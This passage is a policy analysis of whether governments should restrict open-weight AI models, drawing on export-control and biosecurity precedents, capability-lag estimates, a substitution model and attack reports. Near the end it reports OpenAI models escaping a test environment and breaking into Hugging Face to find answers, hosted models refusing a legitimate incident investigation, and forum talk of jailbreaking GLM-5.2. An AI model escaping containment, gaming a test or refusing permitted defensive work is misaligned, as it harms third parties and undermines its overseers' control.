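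HP pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan in November 2015. The company bought newly discovered software flaws at these contests and immediately passed them to the affected software makers. It saw no easy way to get export licences that quickly. HP reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal advice, though an HP manager would not confirm the figure to Threatpost. *PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, by the organiser, Ruiu (2015), called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new Wassenaar wording. The contest still went ahead while Ruiu looked for other sponsors.

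HP still planned to take part in the sister contest in Canada the following spring. Canada belonged to the same arrangement as Japan, but both HP and Ruiu found Canada's national rules much clearer. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) stresses that each member state decides how to apply the common list, which helps explain the difference. One company's decision is weak evidence, but it is a rare direct comparison of a clear rule with an unclear one.

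In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and narrowed the main control to software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software. Hinck noted that the definition might still cover legitimate tools with other purposes. Commerce did not issue its own new rule until 2021.

The dispute is only a partial guide to AI. The Wassenaar wording controlled what researchers sent to others, while a threat against Chinese models affects what they can obtain. A researcher who gives up Qwen can often switch to Llama, but a security researcher has no substitute for describing a flaw when reporting it. The closest parallel in AI is a team that strips the safeguards from a model and wants to send the altered copy to colleagues abroad. Security researchers also had large companies lobbying for them, and they still needed four years to get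 the exemptions.

In virology, the US government stopped some work first and wrote the rules later. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The health department, HHS, halted the work it was funding under contracts and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. The announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The pause disrupted, for example, the search for a small animal in which to study MERS, as GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported.

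The pause directly affected few projects. The Congressional Research Service found that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013. But the affected scientists waited a long time, until HHS lifted its pause in December 2017. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that HHS then reviewed two of the frozen projects and approved both with changes.

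A second pause, in 2025, had vaguer limits. In May, President Trump ordered an end to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Before it had guidance to offer, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told scientists to check their own projects for research that might qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House then missed its deadline for the policy, Reason (2025) reported.

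By the end of July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) objected that the suspended work included research "long recognized as essential to public health". The government published its policy on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. Even then, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had worked out how to apply the policy.

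The 2014 pause applied to three named kinds of virus, while the 2025 order applied to a broad category and affected many scientists working on a bacterium. This suggests that loose wording can do more harm than a pause, although different officials applied the two policies. Both went further than a threat because the government withheld funding. Corporate AI laboratories do not depend on federal grants, and a university group can often continue a project with a different model. A warning like the Treasury secretary's would probably harm AI research less than these pauses harmed virology.

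### When a ban exempts research

A research exemption has to specify who counts as a researcher. A company's safety team might qualify, but independent scientists and professors who also run startups are less clear cases. Somebody then has to approve each applicant and decide where they may keep the model.

The United States has run such a system since the 1990s for "select agents", pathogens and toxins that someone could use as weapons. Morse (2015) traces its history in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*. At first, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received the agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. Laboratories must now register their stocks, and everyone with access must pass a government background check. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes and, unless they are permanent residents,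 most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. For the 13 most dangerous agents, a laboratory also needs three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. By the end of 2012, the programme had registered over 400 facilities and approved more than 13,000 people.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues tried to measure how these rules had affected research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided the counts by the research funding awarded. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. The last column follows from their figures.

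| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing the anthrax and Ebola increases by the *Klebsiella* increase crudely corrects for this, and leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

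The scientists the team interviewed complained mostly about paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said she needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-security one for training.

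Yet Dias and colleagues found that the field grew, with more papers per year, more authors and more institutions, though authors also left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decrease may mean that some partners withdrew from work the rules barely restricted.

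Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original system, doubts that the regulations caused all of the extra cost. The study did not separate the cost of regulation from the price of animals and high-security laboratories, or from universities' growing practice of charging salaries to grants. Funding also jumped after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend much of it on buildings before it publishes more. Most scientists don't seem to object to regulation itself. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

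AI researchers would probably face delays and fixed costs too. A secure computing cluster costs almost as much for two researchers as for twenty, which favours rich universities. Select-agent research did not concentrate in a few institutions, but the government was spending heavily on it at the time, and a research exemption for AI might come with no funding.

The argument for secure facilities is weaker once a model is public. Morse reports a similar objection to the select-agent rules, that people with some training can isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature. K3 is much easier to obtain than anthrax. If an American university had to keep a file in a secure facility when anyone abroad could download it, the rule would burden honest researchers and prevent very little. The same precautions would make sense for unpublished weights.

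The early select-agent rules treated every listed organism alike, which made research on the less dangerous ones harder than necessary. Officials created a stricter top tier only after a presidential order in 2010. AI rules could avoid that mistake by exempting small and old models from the start.

### When a restriction excludes people

The select-agent law bars citizens of a few countries. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was much broader. A Canadian doctoral student at an American university would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. Anthropic described the trusted organisations that Commerce later readmitted as ones that ran or defended critical infrastructure, so a university group studying the model itself had no obvious way to join them.

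A rule that bars some members of a research group from using a model can affect the whole group. A professor would have to keep certain students away from the model and perhaps from discussions of unpublished results obtained with it. Most professors would probably choose a different model. If the rule applied to a downloaded model, the university would have to enforce it on its own machines, because no provider would be checking accounts.

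Account restrictions cause a different problem for safety researchers, who have to send a model dangerous requests to test whether it refuses them. This looks like misuse to an automated filter. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. A provider that fears government penalties for missing a real attacker has more reason to close such accounts before investigating.

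Restricting the use of a hosted model does little extra harm to interpretability research, because outsiders already lacked the weights. It does more harm to evaluation. A team comparing models every month would have had no June figures for Fable, and a year-long exclusion could leave foreign laboratories unable to check claims about the strongest systems.

### Vetted access, and research that should wait

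Some researchers think developers can provide much of the value of open weights without publishing them. In 2022 Toby Shevlane described an approach called structured access, in which a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and controls what users can do with the model. The developer might give approved scientists more access than ordinary customers, letting them read the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it or run it without filters. It could also keep old versions available so that scientists can repeat their experiments.

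This is technically realistic. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, already lets researchers run interpretability experiments remotely on large open models. If a closed developer offered something similar, most of the research in the first table could go ahead. The main exception would be work on data that must not leave a hospital. Scientists could also study the strongest models, which are often unpublished.

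The developer would still choose who may examine its product, and could withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Having an independent body select the researchers, with a contract guaranteeing their right to publish, would reduce this problem. Vetting could work for the few groups that need a frontier model, but hardly for everyone who now downloads a small one. The select-agent programme had approved about 13,000 people, whereas Dong and colleagues found almost 23,000 papers using open-weight models in language processing alone.

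*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, gives another reason not to rely on the developer. It treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. For example, a hospital's software may fail because of how it combines a harmless model with patient records. The people who built the software need to test that combination themselves, and vetted access to a laboratory's servers would not help them much.

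Some research ought to be slowed, though. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the 2014 virology pause "really excellent news". Epstein thinks the most important condition in the policies that came out of the debate was that scientists should create a dangerous pathogen only if it could credibly cause a pandemic anyway. Otherwise the experiment might create the threat it was meant to guard against. In AI, a team might do something similar by training an open model to give better help with biological weapons and then publishing the altered weights to prove it could be done.

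The same policies required that there be no safer way to answer the research question. An AI review board could ask whether a smaller or older model would be enough. Often it would be, since most published work already uses small models. Such a review would slow a few experiments without cutting off everyone who uses open weights.

The board would still need a way to decide which experiments to review. Under American virology policies, this depended on whether researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that their work would produce a dangerous pathogen. Some scientists objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether it should have been done.

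HHS reviewed only four proposals under the test in seven years, although 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might qualify. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was going unreviewed.

The July 2026 policy relies even more on judgement, because it replaces a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what could go wrong (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). An AI rule could instead name specific models, so researchers would know exactly which ones it covered, but a team could then do the same dangerous fine-tuning on an unlisted model.

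## Does withholding a model give society time to prepare?

Advocates of restricting open weights often argue that a delay gives society time to prepare. A hospital, for example, could patch its software before criminals could download a model that finds the flaws in it. The delay usually ends within months, because no country controls every developer and another one publishes a similar model. Its value depends on how long it lasts and on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the time.

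### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

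The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give K3's lag in months, but places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 did not turn any of them into full control over what code the target ran, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

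The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone had already got it into the network. However, the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

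Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has since become the best open model at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared it in October with the earlier scores of closed models. The gap is shorter for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

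The table adds estimates from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026); and a CAISI evaluation described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Ability tested, and date of the estimate or test (2026) | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (December) | 3 | Raschka |
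| General ability, best American open model (December) | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January (May) | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 8 | Digital Watch |
| Length of task a model can complete (September) | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (September) | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks (July) | 4 | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks (July) | almost 7 | AISI |
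| Index of cyber ability (October) | 6 to 7 | Lee and Barry |

How far open models trail closed ones depends partly on what developers train their models to do. In *Prediction*, Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, compared open and closed models on 18 tests. The open models' lag on coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, but their lag on most other tests grew moderately, so the average stayed just under five months.

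GLM-5.3 shows the same effect within cybersecurity. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws, and it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a test of finding known ones but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

Long tasks can show a larger gap than short ones because a model that gets stuck on one step never reaches the rest. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain K3's weakness at hacking. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible because a model trained on Fable's public answers would learn least in areas where Fable's safeguards block answers.

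The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind every day after that. *How far behind are open models* counts the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and any open model doing so. This count matters most to defenders, because it measures how long they had the ability to themselves. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the head start may be longer.

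Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how long withholding a model gives society to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. AISI warns that its results do not carry over to other abilities, so they cannot be used to estimate how long society would have to prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks.

### Who waits longest

The gap between release dates does not show how long a given attacker has to wait, because a spy agency might steal the weights of a closed model and a criminal might buy access from a reseller. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of these differences. It includes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised gangs; opportunists, who attack mainly when good tools are cheap and easy to get; and defenders, who are spread across many organisations.

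If a developer withholds its model, each group looks for a substitute, another model good enough for the same purpose. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next week is the same however long it has been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ, its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, adversaries would find a substitute first about 58% of the time.

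A restriction meant to hold adversaries back could therefore leave defenders waiting longer, which Commey calls access inversion. To measure it, Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have a substitute and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. The total always rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so under a restriction the faster group has the advantage at any discount rate.

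A government may care more about a fixed date, such as one year from now. Without release, the chance that a group has found a substitute for the model by then is 1 − e^(−λ). Immediate release would raise the chance that the group has either the model or a substitute to 100%. On average, release therefore adds e^(−λ) times the capability a group gains from having the model.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by immediate release |
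|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | close to 0 | close to 1 |

This assumes the model is equally useful to everyone. Release would add more to adversaries than to defenders if the model were over about 28% more useful to adversaries, or if defenders found substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

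The bottom row matters at least as much as the comparison between the first two rows. If a unit counted the same whoever held it, release would add about 1.39 units to attackers and 0.50 to defenders. Commey instead weights each group's gain by the harm or protection it leads to, since an amateur with a powerful model may do far less damage than a professional. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and how much harm they do, and Commey assumes values for both.

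### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. This defender-first window helps only if those defenders have protection in place before the weights come out and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

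where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey assumes a deployment rate of 2.5 a year, which means that defenders need almost five months on average.

| Length of window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |
| No end date | 72% |

Lengthening the window beyond six months adds little, because adversaries are increasingly likely to have found a substitute by then. Faster deployment by defenders would help more. If they needed one month on average instead of five, a 30-day window would succeed about 61% of the time, roughly as often as a six-month window at the slower speed.

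In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that selected security partners could use the model first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Under Commey's formula, such a short window has about a 9% chance of success, though Z.ai's partners may have worked much faster than Commey assumes.

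Some defenders can move quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months.

But fixing a bug doesn't protect users until they install the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the bug. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Withholding a model could leave people worse off if software makers publish fixes in the meantime but users don't install them.

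Broader changes to a system's design may last longer than individual patches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how, after several reports of attacks escaping Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, Mozilla redesigned the vulnerable part instead of fixing the bugs one by one. The AI models then tried and failed to get past the browser's layered defences. A defence of this kind may still work against a stronger model released a year later.

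### Which policy wins in the model

Commey compares four policies: keeping a model hosted, giving defenders access first, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. The comparison includes ordinary benefits such as privacy and competition, and the harm from copies that nobody can recall. Under the main assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum used in the analysis.

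Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and counted how often each policy came first. The second column of figures comes from repeating this with wider input ranges.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Hosted access only | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

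With narrower ranges, hosted access came first in only 7.7% of cases. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. A supporter of open weights could cite the first column and an opponent the second, but neither column provides much evidence about an actual model.

How the results change with the inputs is more informative. As opportunistic misuse increases from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of cases in which hosted access wins rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. Faster substitution by adversaries lowers that share by a smaller amount, from 25.3% to 12.9%. At least in this model, a government deciding whether to withhold an AI model would learn more from counting casual attackers than from estimating how fast a spy agency could get something similar.

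The biggest weakness of Commey's model is its assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a common substitute for a closed American AI model is the next open Chinese one, which everybody can download on the same day. That narrows the gap between the rates at which the two groups find substitutes, although theft and resold access still favour criminals, and some defenders lack the hardware to run a large model. Commey acknowledges that the assumption rules out such shared events. Commey's model also treats a substitute as either found or not, even though GLM-5.3 could replace a closed model for finding flaws but not for a long attack.

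### What attackers are doing with open models

In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used automated hacking programs that security testers had built to check their clients' defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

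The programs need a language model to direct them. According to the NCSC's post, quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), attackers combined the programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Criminals had been interested in open models for months by then. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its safeguards. The South Korean bank breaches in the autumn also reportedly involved an open DeepSeek model.

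These reports show that attackers use open models, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities, but attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. If all open models disappeared, some of the attackers could presumably buy stolen or resold access to a hosted model.

Attackers without access to open models would probably have to pay more. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a gang that tries thousands of targets, that difference could determine whether an attack is worth attempting. An open model can therefore add risk even when it gives attackers no new skill.

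### Should governments wait for a disaster?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting until a first small disaster before campaigning to restrict open weights. He argues that the public hates preparing for a threat but demands action once it has hurt somebody, so a campaign for an early ban would fail and would use up the goodwill of people who worry about AI. He thinks early action makes sense only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

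Alexander thinks a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it can win would give no warning, but criminals who use open models would. He writes that hackers might cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments would then act. He expects biological attacks to give warning too, because AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The one serious objection he sees is that these attacks are so rare that AI might reach the higher level before anybody tries one.

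The attacks in autumn 2026 look quite like the small disaster Alexander had in mind, at least for hacking. By early December the US government had not reacted with the panic he predicted, and no federal law banned open weights. One reason may be that a hacked company often can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without one. Alexander's prediction may still come true after a larger attack.

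A ban passed after a disaster would also come too late for the models already published. This is a tolerable problem for hacking, because defenders can patch the flaws an old model can find. Dangerous advice about biology could stay useful for much longer, so Alexander's argument is weaker there.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped build open models, thinks the delay between closed and open models already gives society a buffer. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), he writes that the buffer is short whether it lasts three months or nine, and that open models will eventually reach every important threshold regardless of the law. He suspects that heavy regulation would lead much of the world to think it no longer had to prepare.

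But Lambert does not want every model to be open. He thought in July that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm, but he also wrote that a model truly alone at the frontier would pose serious risks if its weights were public. He wants governments and other independent bodies to become much better at testing models, through an effort on the scale of the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

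The evidence for the lulling effect is thin. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and this did not calm people down. AISI says the jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings, and Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in a month. A restriction that comes with a clear account of the danger can make people prepare harder. There was no ban on open models to lull the victims of the autumn attacks, yet the NCSC said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. Lambert may be right that people would waste extra time, but many were already wasting time without a ban.

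### Do open models favour defenders?

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders. In July an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Commey recounts that hosted models refused to analyse the intrusion because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company completed the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Delangue says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

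Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its defences in a week, the time a ransomware gang needs to change its tactics. David Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The autumn's attacks fit this view better than Delangue's. Still, the Hugging Face case shows that a defender may need an open model when a hosted one refuses to help.

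Anthropic's Dario Amodei also disputes that openness favours defenders, and cites biological weapons. A company can use the same model as its attacker to find and fix a flaw in its software, but nobody can patch a human body in the same way. Even if a model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people, while a contagious disease would spread by itself.

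None of the reports from late 2026 cover biological attacks, so they neither support nor weaken Amodei's example. But as a rough guide, Commey's formula implies that if a new protection took two years on average to put in place, a six-month window would succeed only about 18% of the time, compared with 60% at Commey's usual rate. A delay long enough for many software makers would be of little use for vaccines. It would be reasonable to wait a few months before publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws, and much longer before publishing one that gives serious help with biological weapons.

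### A deadline or a threat

Defenders can plan around a delay if they know how long it will last. A hospital with six months' notice can order new equipment, schedule a weekend of downtime, and postpone less urgent work. Security researchers have used fixed deadlines for years. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Commey notes that a defender-first window has the same structure as a delay before disclosure.

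Two Chinese companies set deadlines of this kind in 2026, eleven days for Moonshot's K3 and two weeks for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A government could set a longer one by ordering developers not to publish a model before a stated date. Defenders would have to be ready by that date or by the day a foreign laboratory published a similar model, whichever came first.

A vague threat gives defenders no date to plan for. The Treasury secretary warned of sanctions five days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, and Moonshot published them on time. The threat gave defenders no extra time, and it may have made some of them wait longer for a model. Suppose that fear of regulators halves the rate at which banks adopt a substitute, from Commey's 0.70 a year to 0.35, but does not slow criminals. The banks' average wait rises to almost three years, and the chance that adversaries get there first rises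 from 58% to 73%. The halving is an invented figure, but the direction of the effect follows from banks taking such threats more seriously than criminals do.

Even when legal uncertainty delays a model's release, as it did with Meta in Europe, other people can't plan around the delay, because the developer may change its mind as soon as its lawyers think the legal risk is lower.

An explicit order with no end date is not much better than a regulatory threat. When the June order on Anthropic's models took effect, a company that depended on Mythos 5 to find its own flaws could not tell whether to wait or switch to a weaker model.

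Commey would tie the withholding period to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise install them. Milestones measure protection directly, whereas defenders may do little before a fixed date. But a few slow organisations could delay the release indefinitely while adversaries found substitutes. A rule could set a latest release date and also require published figures on how much of the work defenders had finished.

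Even without a rule, the release of an open model can also act as a deadline for defenders. After Z.ai published a smaller version of GLM-5.3, a programmer wrote in jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* that the industry was running out of time and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned of a further jump in what the best models can do. If open models match that jump six or seven months later, as Lee and Barry's estimate would suggest, defenders have until about June or July 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps, so the date could be later. An unusually strong release from Z.ai or Moonshot could make it earlier.

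## Can neutral parties still harden their systems?

Most of the people who defend computers against AI-assisted attacks have no part in the dispute over open weights. A regional hospital, a volunteer who maintains a free software library and a bank in a third country do not build frontier models or decide who may use them. These neutral parties can still lose access to a model because of a restriction aimed at Moonshot or at foreign spies. How much that weakens their security depends on what they used the model for.

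### Where a strong model helps

Hardening a system requires finding its flaws, confirming them, and writing and installing fixes. Strong models have made finding flaws much easier. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Specialists checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical.

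The later steps depend more on staff and time. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-generated bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that own their code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Businesses using a scanning product built on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the work, since open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a careful disclosure process. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These totals mix serious and minor problems, but they suggest that paid staff with a weaker model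 can fix more than volunteers with the best model.

A model can also draft the fix, and many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos for this. Someone still has to review the draft, because AI-generated patches can introduce new risks (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that some partners also have Mythos translate old code into languages that prevent common memory errors. This can remove a whole class of flaws, but it takes more engineering time than a patch.

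Hospitals mostly handle the last step in securing software, which is installing fixes. They run software that other people wrote, and often cannot change the software in a scanner or an infusion pump without the manufacturer. Finding a new flaw in a pump therefore does a hospital little good by itself. To install fixes, a hospital needs a list of its machines, someone to test the updates, and permission to take equipment out of service for an hour. An AI model can help with the list and the testing.

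### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole credentials, moved between internal systems over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The company's own AI tools flagged the intrusion from a pattern in its security records. To work out what the intruder had done, staff wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys, reconstruct the sequence and identify the stolen credentials. They first tried leading hosted models. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

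The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With AI doing the reading, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

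This case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block an honest defender during an emergency, and that the defender can use a downloaded model instead. It also shows that a defender does not always need a model as strong as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best closed models, but reading a log is easier than breaking into a network.

One incident can't show how often defenders get locked out. Hugging Face is an AI company and had the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, which few hospitals have. It also has a commercial interest in open models, though it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company did not name the models that blocked its requests. An account with special access might have worked, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face one afterwards.

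Restricting open weights would not have prevented the breach, because the models that carried it out were closed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) makes a similar point about banning Chinese models, since the OpenAI model ran on American chips in an American data centre. But a ban on business use of Chinese models would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate. The company might have managed with an American open model, but there were few strong ones.

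Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to vet it before an incident. A regulatory threat interferes with this preparation. Engineers will use whatever works in an emergency, but a company that vets a model in advance usually asks its lawyers, who may not want to approve a Chinese model.

### Have hosted providers widened access?

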